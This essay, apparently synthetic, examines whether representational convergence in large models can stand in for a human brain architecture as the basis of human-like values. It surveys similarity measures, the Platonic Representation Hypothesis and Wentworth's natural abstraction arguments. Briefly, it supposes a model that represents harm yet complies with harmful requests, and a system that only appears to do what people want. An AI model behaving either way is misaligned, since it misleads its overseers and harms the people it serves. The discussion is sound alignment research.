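# Whether representational convergence in large AI models can replace a shared brain architecture as the basis of human-like values

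## Architecture, representation and how similarity is measured

Representational convergence is the reported tendency of artificial neural networks, as they grow and improve, to develop more similar internal responses to the same pictures or sentences, and perhaps responses more like those of human brains. Some researchers dispute that this happens. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gave the idea its best-known form, that networks trained on different data and objectives converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The idea bears on how to build AI systems whose values people would recognize as like their own.

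A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as it would. Companies now build AI systems differently. They train a large language model, a network that learns to predict text, and then shape its behavior with further training. An emulation would inherit the human brain's architecture, meaning its fixed layout: the kinds of units it has, how they connect and which signals train them. A language model has whatever layout its engineers chose. This difference is a reason to prefer emulation if human-like values depend on the human layout, but a much weaker one if a very different network can learn the same value concepts from data alone. Whether a model needs the human architecture to hold value concepts like ours depends partly on what "like" means, because two systems can be alike in several ways.

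### Four things that two systems can share

Two systems can share an architecture, learned weights, representations or behavior. Weights are the strengths of a network's connections, learned in training, and correspond roughly to the strengths of synapses in a brain. A representation is the pattern of activity that an input produces in a network or brain region, written as a vector, a list with one number per unit. Behavior is the system's output, such as a label for a photograph, the next word of a sentence or a person's choice.

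Architecture does not determine a network's weights, since training the same architecture twice from different random starting values produces two different sets. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that this difference is often superficial, because reordering the units of one network to match the other tends to bring their weights into the same region.

Architecture also does not determine the representations a network learns. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) compared networks trained on different image collections. The early layers had learned similar representations, but the later layers had not.

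Networks that behave alike can also have different internal representations. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared many recurrent networks, which carry a state forward from one step to the next, on three tasks. For each task, the representations clustered by architecture, even though every network had trained on the same problem. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites two further papers, from 2025, in which networks agree in function but differ in their internal representations.

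The opposite case, shared representations without shared behavior, has a biological example. MRC CBU's *Object representations match closely between man and monkey*, a page from a Cambridge brain research unit, describes a comparison of how the two species respond to the same 92 images in inferior temporal cortex, a region that serves object recognition. Images that evoke similar activity in one species mostly do so in the other. A monkey still does very little of what a person does with a photograph. (Monkey and human brains also have much of their layout in common, so this is no example of shared representations across different architectures. Whether those exist, and how far they go, is the matter in dispute.)

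Unlike architecture, representations and behavior, weights have no meaning apart from the architecture whose connections they belong to. If two systems share both architecture and weights, the same inputs will produce the same representations and behavior in each. Brain emulation aims to reproduce all four. A language model shares neither the brain's architecture nor its synaptic strengths, so anything human-like about it must lie in its representations and behavior.

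### Having a value concept, acting on it and extending it

A value concept is a representation that distinguishes situations by a standard such as harm, fairness or honesty. A confidence trickster has an excellent concept of honesty, since he needs it to judge what his victims will believe and what will give him away. He lacks the motive, which is a disposition to let the concept guide his choices as it guides an honest person's. Similarly, a language model could represent a request as harmful and still comply with it.

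Value generalization is how a system's evaluations and choices extend to cases unlike those it learned from. Suppose two people both condemn a shopkeeper who sells a heater with a hidden fault, one because the buyer could get hurt and the other because the shopkeeper concealed something. Their verdicts agree until they meet a case that separates danger from concealment, such as a hidden fault that could never hurt anyone. To generalize as people do, a system has to draw roughly the same distinctions among new cases that people would, including cases that nobody thought to put in the training data.

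Measures of representational similarity bear directly only on the first of these, the concept, and even there Landau and Keren (2026) urge caution in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. They draw on a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A brain state that occurs when someone sees a dog may also occur when the person sees a horse in bad light. Correlation alone does not settle whether the state represents dogs, dogs and badly lit horses, or a certain pattern of light on the retina. Similarly, a state in a language model that rises with descriptions of harm could track harm or the tone in which people write about harm. On the theories Landau and Keren find most helpful, what a state represents depends on its function, particularly on how later parts of the system use it. Two systems might then relate every situation to the others in the same way and still not represent the same thing.

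Landau and Keren direct this argument at strong claims that models recover the structure of reality, and they accept the engineering use of "representation" as sound and useful. They also consider whether a state needs an evolutionary history to have content, as some theories hold. The philosopher Nicholas Shea thinks that learning from feedback can supply what evolution supplied in animals, and Landau and Keren find this reply promising. If Shea is right, lacking an evolved brain does not by itself prevent a trained network from having value concepts.

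### Comparing the relations among inputs

*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) sets out a common scheme for comparing two systems, whether brains or networks. "Alignment" in the title means representational similarity, whereas AI safety researchers use the word for an AI system's having the values its makers intend. In the scheme, both systems receive the same inputs, each yields a table of measurements, and a function scores how well the tables match. With $n$ inputs, the tables are matrices $X$ and $Y$, each with $n$ rows and a column for each unit in its system, so the number of columns can differ.

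Row $i$ of each matrix holds the response to the same input, but the columns can't be matched in advance because nobody knows which unit of a language model corresponds to which patch of cortex, or whether any does. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, identified this as a main obstacle to testing network models against brain recordings. Comparing relations among the rows avoids the problem. For example, if situation 1 resembles situation 2 more than situation 3 in one system, researchers can check whether the same is true in the other.

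The kernel is the full table of such relations. Huh and colleagues define its entries as

$$K_{ij} = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle,$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the activity vector for input $i$ and the angle brackets stand for the inner product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. In matrix form $K = XX^\top$. The kernel has $n$ rows and $n$ columns however many units the system has, so kernels from systems of any size fit side by side. The inputs need not even be of one kind. Huh and colleagues gave photographs to vision models and the matching captions to language models, and compared the two kernels.

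A kernel omits some information by design. Rotating every activity vector by the same $U$ leaves the kernel unchanged, because $XUU^\top X^\top = XX^\top$. The kernel therefore doesn't show which unit carried what information. This is usually desirable, since the numbering of units in a trained network is arbitrary.

An invented example will make the measures concrete. Two systems, A and B, each have a single unit, and five situations produce these levels of activity:

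| | Situation | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A friend forgets a promise to help with a move | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | A shopkeeper hides a fault in a heater | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | A guest praises a bad meal | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | A driver speeds past a school | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | A man punches a stranger | 8 | 9 |

Both systems put the situations in the same order, from the bad meal up to the punch, but they space them differently.

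### Measures that use every pair

Neuroscientists developed representational similarity analysis (RSA), and Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe it step by step. For each pair of inputs, compute how dissimilar the two activity patterns are, for instance as the straight-line distance between them or as one minus their correlation. These values fill a dissimilarity matrix with $n(n-1)/2$ distinct entries, which comes to 4,186 for a set of 92 images. Then correlate the entries $d^A_{ij}$ from one system with the entries $d^B_{ij}$ from the other:

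$$\mathrm{RSA}(A,B) = \mathrm{rankcorr}\left(d^A_{ij},\, d^B_{ij}\right) \quad \text{over all pairs } i<j.$$

Nili and colleagues recommend a rank correlation because brain scans may distort the underlying distances in a nonlinear way. A rank correlation depends only on whether larger dissimilarities in one system go with larger ones in the other. With straight-line distances, the score therefore does not change under rotation, overall scaling or any stretching of the distances that keeps their order. In the example, each system has ten distances, and the Spearman rank correlation between the two sets is 0.79.

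Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also uses every pair but keeps the sizes of the similarities. Kornblith and colleagues introduced it as a way to compare neural networks. First subtract from each column of $X$ and $Y$ its own mean, then compute

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries in a matrix. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives a geometric reading: the score is the cosine of the angle between the two centered kernels, each treated as one long vector. It runs from 0 to 1. For systems with one unit each it reduces to the squared correlation. The centered activities in the example are (−2, −1, −4, 3, 4) and (−1, 0, −5, 2, 4). Their products sum to 44 and the squares of each list sum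 to 46, so CKA is $44^2/46^2$, or about 0.91.

CKA ignores rotation and overall scale, but it responds when one direction of activity stretches relative to the others, and the directions in which activity varies most dominate the score. Kornblith and colleagues didn't make it ignore every invertible linear map, including such stretches, because they proved that a measure that does so gives the same score to all representations whose activity vectors for the inputs are linearly independent. That can happen whenever a system has at least as many units as there are inputs. Large networks have thousands of units, and many experiments use fewer inputs than that, so such a measure would often be useless.

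### Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap

For their own tests, Huh and colleagues judged CKA too strict, because it counts the exact degree of similarity between things that have nothing to do with each other. Their example is an orange and Bill Gates. They relied instead on mutual nearest-neighbor overlap, which looks only at each input's closest companions. Write $N_k^A(i)$ for the $k$ inputs nearest to input $i$ in system A, and $N_k^B(i)$ for the same in system B. The score is the average share of neighbors in common:

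$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\lvert N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i) \rvert}{k}.$$

Take $k = 2$ in the example. In system A, situation 1 has an activity of 2, which lies 1 away from situation 2, 2 away from situation 3, 5 away from situation 4 and 6 away from situation 5. Its two nearest neighbors are 2 and 3. In system B the corresponding distances are 1, 4, 3 and 5, so the neighbors are 2 and 4. The systems agree on one neighbor of two, an overlap of 1/2. The other situations work the same way:

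| Situation | Neighbors in A | Neighbors in B | In common | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2, 3} | {2, 4} | {2} | 1/2 |
| 2 | {1, 3} | {1, 4} | {1} | 1/2 |
| 3 | {1, 2} | {1, 2} | {1, 2} | 1 |
| 4 | {2, 5} | {2, 5} | {2, 5} | 1 |
| 5 | {2, 4} | {2, 4} | {2, 4} | 1 |

The average is 4/5, or 0.8.

With only five items, neighbors often coincide by chance. If the two systems were unrelated, B's neighbors would in effect be a random choice of $k$ from the $n-1$ other inputs, so each of A's neighbors would have a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of being among them. The expected overlap is then $k/(n-1)$, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Here that is 2/4, the same as the overlap of 1/2 for situation 1. Koepke and colleagues correct for chance by subtracting the chance level $c$ from the score $s$ and rescaling, $(s-c)/(1-c)$, which turns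 the average of 0.8 into 0.6.

Chance agreement matters little when the set of inputs is large. Huh and colleagues used $k = 10$ and 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia, so the chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

Neighbor overlap ignores rotation, scale, the distances themselves, the order of the neighbors within the set of $k$, and the arrangement of everything outside that set. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that a nonlinear change to all distances that preserves their order leaves every neighbor set intact but can still lower CKA. They rank the measures by strictness. Two systems that agree on all distances must agree on all neighbor sets, but the reverse is not true. A statement that two models "have similar representations" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the measure. For neighbor overlap, one also needs to know $k$ and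 the number of inputs, $n$, because 10 neighbors among 1,024 inputs indicate a much looser similarity than 10 among a million.

Researchers must also choose which layers to compare, because each layer of a network has its own representation. They often score every pair of layers and report the highest value, which can inflate the measured similarity. A large number of units can also inflate it.

### Model stitching

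Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. As Huh and colleagues describe the method, a researcher takes the early layers of a network $f$ and the late layers of a network $g$, and joins them with a simple learned connector $h$:

$$F(x) = g_{\text{late}}\big(h(f_{\text{early}}(x))\big), \qquad h(z) = Wz + b.$$

Only the connector's parameters, $W$ and $b$, need training. If the combined network $F$ performs its task well, the representation in $f$ contains the information that the late layers of $g$ need, in a form that a linear map and a shift can translate. The test doesn't detect differences that the connector can undo, such as rotation and scale, or information in $f$ that $g$ doesn't use.

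Of the measures here, stitching comes closest to addressing Landau and Keren's concern, because it depends on what later parts of a system do with a state. But it still tests performance on only one task, and a connector that lets $g$ label photographs correctly from $f$'s activity provides no evidence about how either network would weigh competing considerations.

### Brain recordings and the brain score

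Most comparisons with human brains in this field rely on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of neurons with a delay of several seconds. The scanner takes these readings in voxels, small cubes of tissue that typically measure two or three millimeters on a side and contain hundreds of thousands of neurons each. Nili and colleagues put the number of voxels for a whole brain at tens to hundreds of thousands. fMRI can cover the whole brain at once, but its resolution is coarse, so two groups of neurons that respond to opposite things will blur into a single reading if they lie in the same voxel. Processing the scans can also distort the results. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, showed that the usual way of estimating activity patterns from noisy scans can put structure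 into a similarity matrix that was not in the brain activity.

RSA applies to such recordings directly, with voxels in place of units. The more common approach is the brain score, which measures how well a regression from a model's activity predicts the recorded activity. For each voxel $v$, the researcher takes the responses $y_v$ to a training set of inputs and the model's activity $X$ for the same inputs, and finds the weights that fit best:

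$$\hat{w}_v = \arg\min_w \; \lVert y_v - Xw \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The term with $\lambda$ is a penalty that keeps the weights small. The researcher then applies the fitted weights to inputs that played no part in the fit, and correlates prediction with measurement:

$$r_v = \mathrm{corr}\left(X_{\text{test}}\hat{w}_v,\; y_{v,\text{test}}\right).$$

The brain score is the average of $r_v$ over voxels. (Brain-Score is also the name of a particular benchmark.) Held-out inputs are essential because when a model has as many units as there are training inputs, an unpenalized regression can usually reproduce any responses, even random numbers. A good fit on the training set would therefore not be evidence of similarity.

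No model can predict a brain recording perfectly, because a voxel responds differently when the same person sees the same picture again. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given that variation. Nili and colleagues describe an upper and a lower estimate of it for RSA. For the upper estimate, they correlate each person's dissimilarity matrix with the average over everyone, which gives too high a value because the average includes that person's own noise. For the lower estimate, they leave that person out of the average. A model that scores below the ceiling leaves something unexplained. When the ceiling is very low, though, reaching it doesn't show how well the model would predict better recordings.

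Researchers often divide the brain score by the ceiling. A correlation of 0.3 under a ceiling of 0.6 then becomes 0.5, which is easy to misread as half of everything the brain region does. (If the researcher squares the correlations first, to get shares of variance, the same data give 0.25.)

Regression is the most permissive comparison described so far. It ignores rotation and scale, apart from the effect of the penalty, and it can also reweight the model's activity in whatever way improves the prediction. Dimensions that do not help get weights near zero, so most of a model's activity could encode distinctions that no human brain makes and barely lower its brain score. The score measures how much of the brain's response can be predicted from the model, not how much of the model has a counterpart in the brain. The second quantity may matter more for human-like values, because the extra dimensions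 could influence the model's choices.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested how reliably such fitted comparisons identify the right model. They used human judgments instead of brain recordings, from a dataset in which people saw three images at a time and chose the odd one out. For each of 20 vision models, they fitted a linear map from the model's activity to 4.5 million of these choices. They then adjusted the models' randomness to match the variability of human answers (a participant agrees with the majority of the others 67.8% of the time). Next, they used each model in turn to generate artificial answers in place of the human ones, refitted all 20 models to those answers from scratch, and checked whether the model that had generated the answers best predicted held-out ones.

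The procedure picked the correct model in fewer than 80% of the simulations, even with millions of training examples. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time, so the procedure is informative despite its errors. Avitan and Golan attribute those errors mainly to the fitted map, which shifts each model's geometry towards the data and makes different models harder to tell apart. It is uncertain whether the procedure would do better or worse with brain recordings, which offer many voxels per trial but far fewer trials. Basic RSA avoids the distortion from fitting because it fits nothing, but it can give a low score to a model that contains the right distinctions with the wrong relative weights.

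## The case that scale makes a shared architecture unnecessary

Huh and colleagues base their hypothesis on the idea that pictures and text are projections of one underlying reality, like the shadows that the prisoners see in Plato's allegory of the cave. For example, a photograph of a street market, its caption and a shopper's memory of the scene all come from the same market. A network that models its own kind of data well enough has to learn regularities of the world behind the data. Because there is only one such world, very different networks should converge, and so should brains, which also have to extract structure from images, sounds and words.

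On this view, the human architecture is one of many that can produce human-like concepts. Huh and colleagues hold that scale is enough for convergence but not necessarily efficient, so a poorly chosen method might need far more data or computation to reach the same representation.

### The evidence from 2024

Huh and colleagues tested whether competent models resemble each other by comparing 78 vision models. Sixty-one were residual networks, an older design, in two sizes. They differed mainly in their training images, some of which were synthetic. The other 17 were vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and relate the patches to each other. To measure competence, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to each model's representations for 19 image-classification tasks. They counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78. Then they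 computed mutual nearest-neighbor overlap on 1,000 photographs of scenes from Places-365. Models that solved many tasks overlapped more with each other than models that solved few.

This result links convergence to competence more than to size. But the models differed in architecture, objective and data all at once. A network trained on synthetic patterns, for example, may be both less competent and less like the others because it was never trained on photographs.

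Huh and colleagues also found a more surprising overlap, between language and vision models. They scored language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) on how well they predicted text from web pages, then compared each one with several vision transformers on the 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia. The language models had trained only on text, and most of the vision models had trained without any. The overlap rose roughly in a straight line with the language model's skill at predicting text, and better vision models also overlapped more with the language models. CLIP, a vision model trained on pictures together with their descriptions, had the highest overlap. Further training to label photographs reduced that overlap, so similarity gained at one stage of training can shrink at the next.

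The overlap reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means a picture and its caption shared between one and two of their ten neighbors on average. That is about 16 times the chance level of 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

The trend also depended on how they measured it. Centered kernel alignment showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. When they compared language models with vision models, the trend became clearer as they looked at fewer neighbors. It appeared when they averaged a language model's activity over the whole caption, but they found no strong signal in the activity at the last word alone. At best, this evidence shows that models increasingly agree about which things are closest to each other, and researchers who later re-analyzed it dispute how much of even that agreement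 survives stricter tests.

Other experiments make the similarity look more usable than the 0.16 figure does. Huh and colleagues cite work by Merullo and colleagues, who stitched a vision model to a language model and got good image captions and answers to questions about pictures. Moschella and colleagues went further by combining separately trained networks without a learned connector, including an encoder trained in English and a decoder trained in French.

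### Why competent models might converge

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. The first, which they call the multitask scaling hypothesis, is that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few. A network that only has to tell day from night could rely on average brightness, the color of the sky or the presence of lit windows. If it must also find people, judge distances and recognize rooms, most of these shortcuts fail. Each training example also constrains which representations work. Predicting text imposes many such constraints at once, because continuing a recipe requires different knowledge from continuing a trial transcript.

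Cao and Yamins had already named this relation the contravariance principle: the harder the task, the smaller the set of solutions. In this form it is close to a tautology, since a harder task is one that fewer systems can do. Convergence also requires the remaining solutions to resemble each other, and two systems could pass every test while having nothing in common internally.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, try to prove this further claim for networks made of layers. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map and a shift turn one network's activity into the other's, and strongly aligned if individual units match one to one, apart from scale. Their first theorem uses the nonlinear step between layers to connect the two kinds of alignment. A common version of that step passes positive activity on and sets negative activity to zero, so each unit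 has a kink at zero. A linear map that mixed several units would put the kinks in the wrong places, so if two networks are weakly aligned both before and after this step, the units that the task uses must match individually.

Write $m$ for the smallest number of units that any solution has to use in the layer, which serves as the measure of how hard the task is, and $d$ for the number of units the layer has. The theorem gives

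$$\text{share of matched units} \;\ge\; \frac{m}{d}.$$

If a task requires 90 units and the layer has 100, at least 90% of the layer's units have a counterpart in the other network. If the layer has 1,000 units, the guarantee falls to 9%. Making a network larger therefore weakens the guarantee unless its tasks also become harder. A second set of theorems shows that if two networks match linearly at the last layer, they also match linearly at every earlier layer.

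Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable. Their proofs support a weaker claim, because they assume two networks of similar layered design, each barely larger than its task requires. The brain is not obviously such a network, and the largest language models may not be either. The theorems are good evidence that hard tasks can determine a network's internal structure once its general layout is given, but they don't show that the layout is unimportant.

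The capacity hypothesis assumes that a single representation is best for a given objective, which Huh and colleagues state openly as a supposition. Two small networks may both be unable to express that representation, so they learn different approximations. Two larger networks can both learn it, even if their architectures differ. On this hypothesis, architecture matters only because it limits what a network can express, and enough size removes the limit. The hypothesis also assumes that training finds the best representation and that different objectives have nearly the same optimum.

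A large network could still fit its data in a needlessly complicated way that no other network shares. Huh and colleagues address this with the simplicity bias hypothesis, which is that deep networks tend towards simple fits, and they expect larger networks to do so more strongly. The tendency arises partly because engineers penalize large weights and partly because of how training itself works. It is an inductive bias, meaning something that makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit its data equally well.

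The simplicity hypothesis is the least secure of the three when models are compared with brains. Hard tasks and a single best representation would constrain any learner. But a preference for simple fits depends on the kind of learner, and what is simple for one kind may be complicated for another. If brains and deep networks rank the possible fits differently, they could have the same experience and perform equally well but still form different representations. Architecture would then matter, contrary to what the capacity hypothesis suggested.

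### What an ideal learner converges to

None of this specifies which representation models are supposed to converge on. Huh and colleagues propose one candidate, derived for an idealized world made up of a sequence of separate events. A learner has no direct access to an event $z$, only to an observation of it, such as a picture $x$ or a sentence $y$. Each event always produces the same observation, and no two events produce the same one.

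Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that two observations taken close together in time are $a$ and $b$, and let $P(a)$ be the overall probability of $a$. A contrastive learner trains by distinguishing real pairs from false ones. With probability $p$ it receives a real pair, drawn from $P(a,b)$. Otherwise it receives a false pair, made of two observations from unrelated moments, which has probability $P(a)P(b)$. The learner gives the pair a score $g$ and estimates the probability that the pair is real as $\sigma(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$.

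For any one pair $(a,b)$, the expected loss is

$$L = -\,p\,P(a,b)\log\sigma(g) \;-\; (1-p)\,P(a)P(b)\log\big(1-\sigma(g)\big).$$

The loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to $g$ is zero, which happens when

$$p\,P(a,b)\,\big(1-\sigma(g)\big) = (1-p)\,P(a)P(b)\,\sigma(g).$$

Since $\sigma(g)/(1-\sigma(g)) = e^{g}$, dividing and taking logarithms gives the best possible score:

$$g^*(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)} + \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

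The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of $a$ and $b$. It is positive if the two occur together more often than they would by chance, negative if they occur together less often, and zero if they are independent. The second term is the same for every pair.

Contrastive learners of the kind Huh and colleagues consider compute their score as an inner product, $g(a,b) = \langle f(a), f(b)\rangle$, which is the entry for $a$ and $b$ in the kernel. At the optimum, therefore,

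$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = K_{\text{PMI}}(a,b) + c.$$

The learner places two things close together to the extent that they occur together more than chance would predict.

Two modalities then agree because of the one-to-one assumption. If picture $x_a$ appears exactly when event $z_a$ happens, the pictures $x_a$ and $x_b$ occur together exactly as often as the events $z_a$ and $z_b$. The same is true of the sentences $y_a$ and $y_b$. All three have the same PMI, so

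$$\langle f_X(x_a), f_X(x_b)\rangle - c_X = K_{\text{PMI}}(z_a,z_b) = \langle f_Y(y_a), f_Y(y_b)\rangle - c_Y.$$

A learner trained only on pictures and a learner trained only on sentences arrive at the same kernel, up to a constant. In this derivation, architecture affects only whether a learner can reach the optimum, so the derivation is the clearest support for the view that a brain-like architecture is unnecessary.

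The derivation has limits even in the idealized world, because not every table of numbers can be a table of inner products. Huh and colleagues prove that an exact representation exists if the world is smooth enough, which requires, among other things, that each event tends strongly to recur near itself. They call this condition somewhat strict and suggest that convergence doesn't need an exact representation. The derivation also assumes a particular kind of contrastive learner, while large language models predict the next piece of text. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that predictive training picks up similar co-occurrence relations, so the result applies to language models by analogy. It would apply to brains only if their learning has a similar optimum.

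Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colors. From a set of small photographs, they sampled 300,000 pixel colors that lay within four pixels of one another and computed the PMI of each pair of colors. For language, they put 20 color words into short sentences such as "This color is red" and took the representations from two language models, one of them trained contrastively. They converted each set of dissimilarities between colors into a three-dimensional layout and compared the layouts with CIELAB, a color space whose distances match the differences people see. The layouts roughly matched CIELAB and one another. However, the researchers had rotated, scaled and, if necessary, flipped each layout to fit CIELAB, and 20 words is a small sample. Still, a model that has only read about colors can arrange them somewhat as people see them. Abdou and colleagues, whose earlier work Huh and colleagues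 reproduced, found that larger language models did so more closely.

### When two events look the same

Colors leave traces in both pixels and words. For moral distinctions the one-to-one assumption is much less likely to be true, as an invented example can show. Suppose that the world contains four kinds of event: intended harm, accidental harm, blame and forgiveness. They occur together with these probabilities:

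| | Blame | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Intended harm | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Accidental harm | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The probabilities are symmetric, so blame followed by intended harm also has probability 0.20, and each kind of event has an overall probability of 0.25. For intended harm, the PMI values are

$$\log\frac{0.20}{0.25\times 0.25} = \log 3.2 \text{ with blame}, \qquad \log\frac{0.05}{0.25\times 0.25} = \log 0.8 \text{ with forgiveness}.$$

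The two values swap for accidental harm. A learner whose observations distinguish intended from accidental harm will place intended harm near blame and accidental harm near forgiveness.

Now suppose that another learner sees only photographs of the outcome, a bruised arm, which looks the same in both cases. For this learner there is one kind of harm with an overall probability of 0.5. It occurs with blame at a probability of 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, and with forgiveness also at 0.25. Both PMI values are

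$$\log\frac{0.25}{0.5\times 0.25} = \log 2,$$

so harm lies equally close to blame and to forgiveness, and the distinction between the two harms is gone. (The example leaves out events that recur beside their own kind, which an exact representation would need. Including them would change the numbers, but the two bruises would still look the same.)

A larger model of the photographs would not recover the difference, because log 2 is the correct answer for its data. In the first world, someone who knows that a harm was intended can expect blame with probability 0.20/0.25, or 80%, while someone who sees only the bruise can expect it with probability 50%. The two learners disagree about what harm is like even though each has reached its optimum.

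Huh and colleagues discuss a counterexample to convergence, the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech," which is hard to convey in a picture. They accept that two models can't converge on the same representation if they have access to fundamentally different information. They suggest a weaker hypothesis, that the similarity between two representations rises only up to a cap set by how much information the inputs share and by the capacity of each model. In a preliminary test that supports this, they had a language model shorten detailed descriptions of images to various lengths, and the longer versions gave higher similarity between language and vision models.

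A cap on convergence between pictures and text may matter less for human-like values than it seems, because the relevant comparison is between a model and a person, and both have language. People often write that someone did something on purpose, so a model trained on text can distinguish deliberate harm from accidental harm. The cap would still affect whatever people learn about harm from pain, touch and the sight of a face but never put into words. The derivation cannot establish how large that part is.

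### From concepts of things to values

Huh and colleagues write mostly about pictures, words and colors. An earlier proposal from AI safety research, John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, carries a similar idea towards values. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides it into three claims:

- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far away from it.
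- **Human-compatibility.** These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence.** Many different cognitive architectures learn roughly the same summaries.

One of his examples is a gear, which consists of an enormous number of moving atoms. To predict what the rest of the gearbox will do, one needs only the gear's angle of rotation, because noise wipes out the influence of everything else. No real system can track all the atoms, so any system that predicts well has to rely on such summaries, whatever it is made of.

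People care about other people, trees and cars, not about arrangements of particles. If the hypothesis is right, an AI system will learn the concepts that human values take as inputs. But it might not learn the values themselves, since it could have our concepts of a person, a promise and a disappointment without representing how much people mind a broken promise.

In an earlier post, *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth argued for the stronger claim. He first imagined a detailed physical simulation of some humans. It would contain their values in the sense that it could predict everything they do, but nobody could point to the part that is the values. Similarly, a simulation of a forest would contain trees but no concept of a tree. Many trained neural networks, by contrast, have a single unit or a simple direction in their activity that responds to trees, although their makers trained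 them only to predict data well. Wentworth attributes this to "tree" being a natural abstraction.

Wentworth argued that human values could be a natural abstraction, even though many people would object that they are accidents of evolution and too arbitrary to qualify. He replied that a tree is also an evolved mess, yet "tree" is a natural abstraction. He thought "human" was clearly another, and expected the concept to include information about human values in roughly the way that the concept of a tree includes information about branching patterns. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple representation of human values.

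The example of the two harms shows how training could produce this. Much of what people write is complaint, apology, praise and excuse, and a model that represents intention can predict what comes next more often than one that doesn't. How people judge actions is a fact about them, which a model can learn from text as it learns facts about trees. This is the reason to expect evaluative representations to converge as descriptive ones are supposed to, and researchers have begun to test whether models' preferences also become more alike as the models get larger. But people agree about trees far more than they agree about punishment or loyalty. Models that predict people well might converge on an accurate representation of moral disagreement, which does not favor any one position.

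Wentworth was much less confident that a system would act on the values it had represented. Any data about what people want, such as their ratings of a system's answers, are only a proxy for what they value. He hoped that further training on such data might lead a system to use its existing model of human values, because that model fits the data well. The data would have to be accurate enough to point to human values but too noisy for the system to learn how people produce the ratings instead. He doubted that such data necessarily exist. He put the chance of success at 10–20% if the system has a simple representation of values, and at about 10% overall. The main failure he expected was a system that only appears to do what people want.

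Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan checked their understanding of this research program with Wentworth before writing the main critique of it, *Natural Abstractions* (2023). They think that intuition and examples substantially support many of the program's key claims, but that its mathematics does not. As of 2023, no theorem implied any version of the claim that different systems learn the same abstractions. The experimental evidence for this claim was mixed. They cite networks that learned different representations of a simple mathematical task, even though they had the same architecture and were trained on the same data in the same order.

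Two of their objections bear directly on values. The first is that the theory considers information but ignores its form. A well-encrypted message contains the same information as the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. Two systems could likewise have equal information about harm, while only one has it in a form that its later stages of processing, or an engineer, could use.

The other objection is that a system might represent only a blend of two variables. The theorems don't rule out a system that represents a weighted sum of a gear's speed and its temperature instead of each separately. Similarly, a system might represent a mixture of harm and social disapproval. It would agree with people in nearly all ordinary cases, where the two go together, and disagree when a harmful act is popular.

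Jenner and colleagues write that it would be especially fortunate if human values were natural abstractions, because even crude alignment methods might then work. If the inputs to values are natural abstractions but the values are not, they think researchers would still benefit, because AI systems would have simple internal representations of many human concepts and so be easier to inspect.

### The argument in five premises

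Put together, the case against needing a human-like brain runs as follows.

1. As artificial networks become larger and more competent, their representations of the same inputs become more similar to each other.
2. Their representations also become more similar to those of human brains.
3. Data, tasks and scale cause this convergence, and a network does not need the human architecture to take part in it.
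4. The convergence extends to value concepts such as harm, fairness and honesty.
5. A system that shares these concepts with people will extend its evaluations to new cases as people do, and will choose accordingly.

Therefore, a trained model can acquire human-like values without a human-like brain, so wanting AI to have such values is at most a weak reason to build brain emulations.

Huh and colleagues argue for the first three premises. Wentworth's posts contain most of the reasoning for the fourth, but his own estimates count against relying on the fifth. The first premise matters mainly as evidence for the others, since networks could all resemble each other without resembling people. The argument works only if the other four are all true. If each has an 80% probability given the earlier ones, the probability that all four are true is about 41%.

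The consequences depend on which premise is false. If the third is false because convergence depends on some feature of the brain's layout, engineers might be able to copy that feature without emulating a whole brain. If the fifth is false, emulation still has an advantage over even a model whose concepts match ours exactly, because an accurate emulation would reproduce a person's motives as well as their concepts.

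## The case that human-like values need a human-like brain

A trained model could fail to acquire human-like values even if networks develop more similar representations as they grow. It might lack the mechanisms that make people find an act cruel or fair. Its concepts might suit an observer unlike us. Or it might represent our values accurately without being motivated to act on them.

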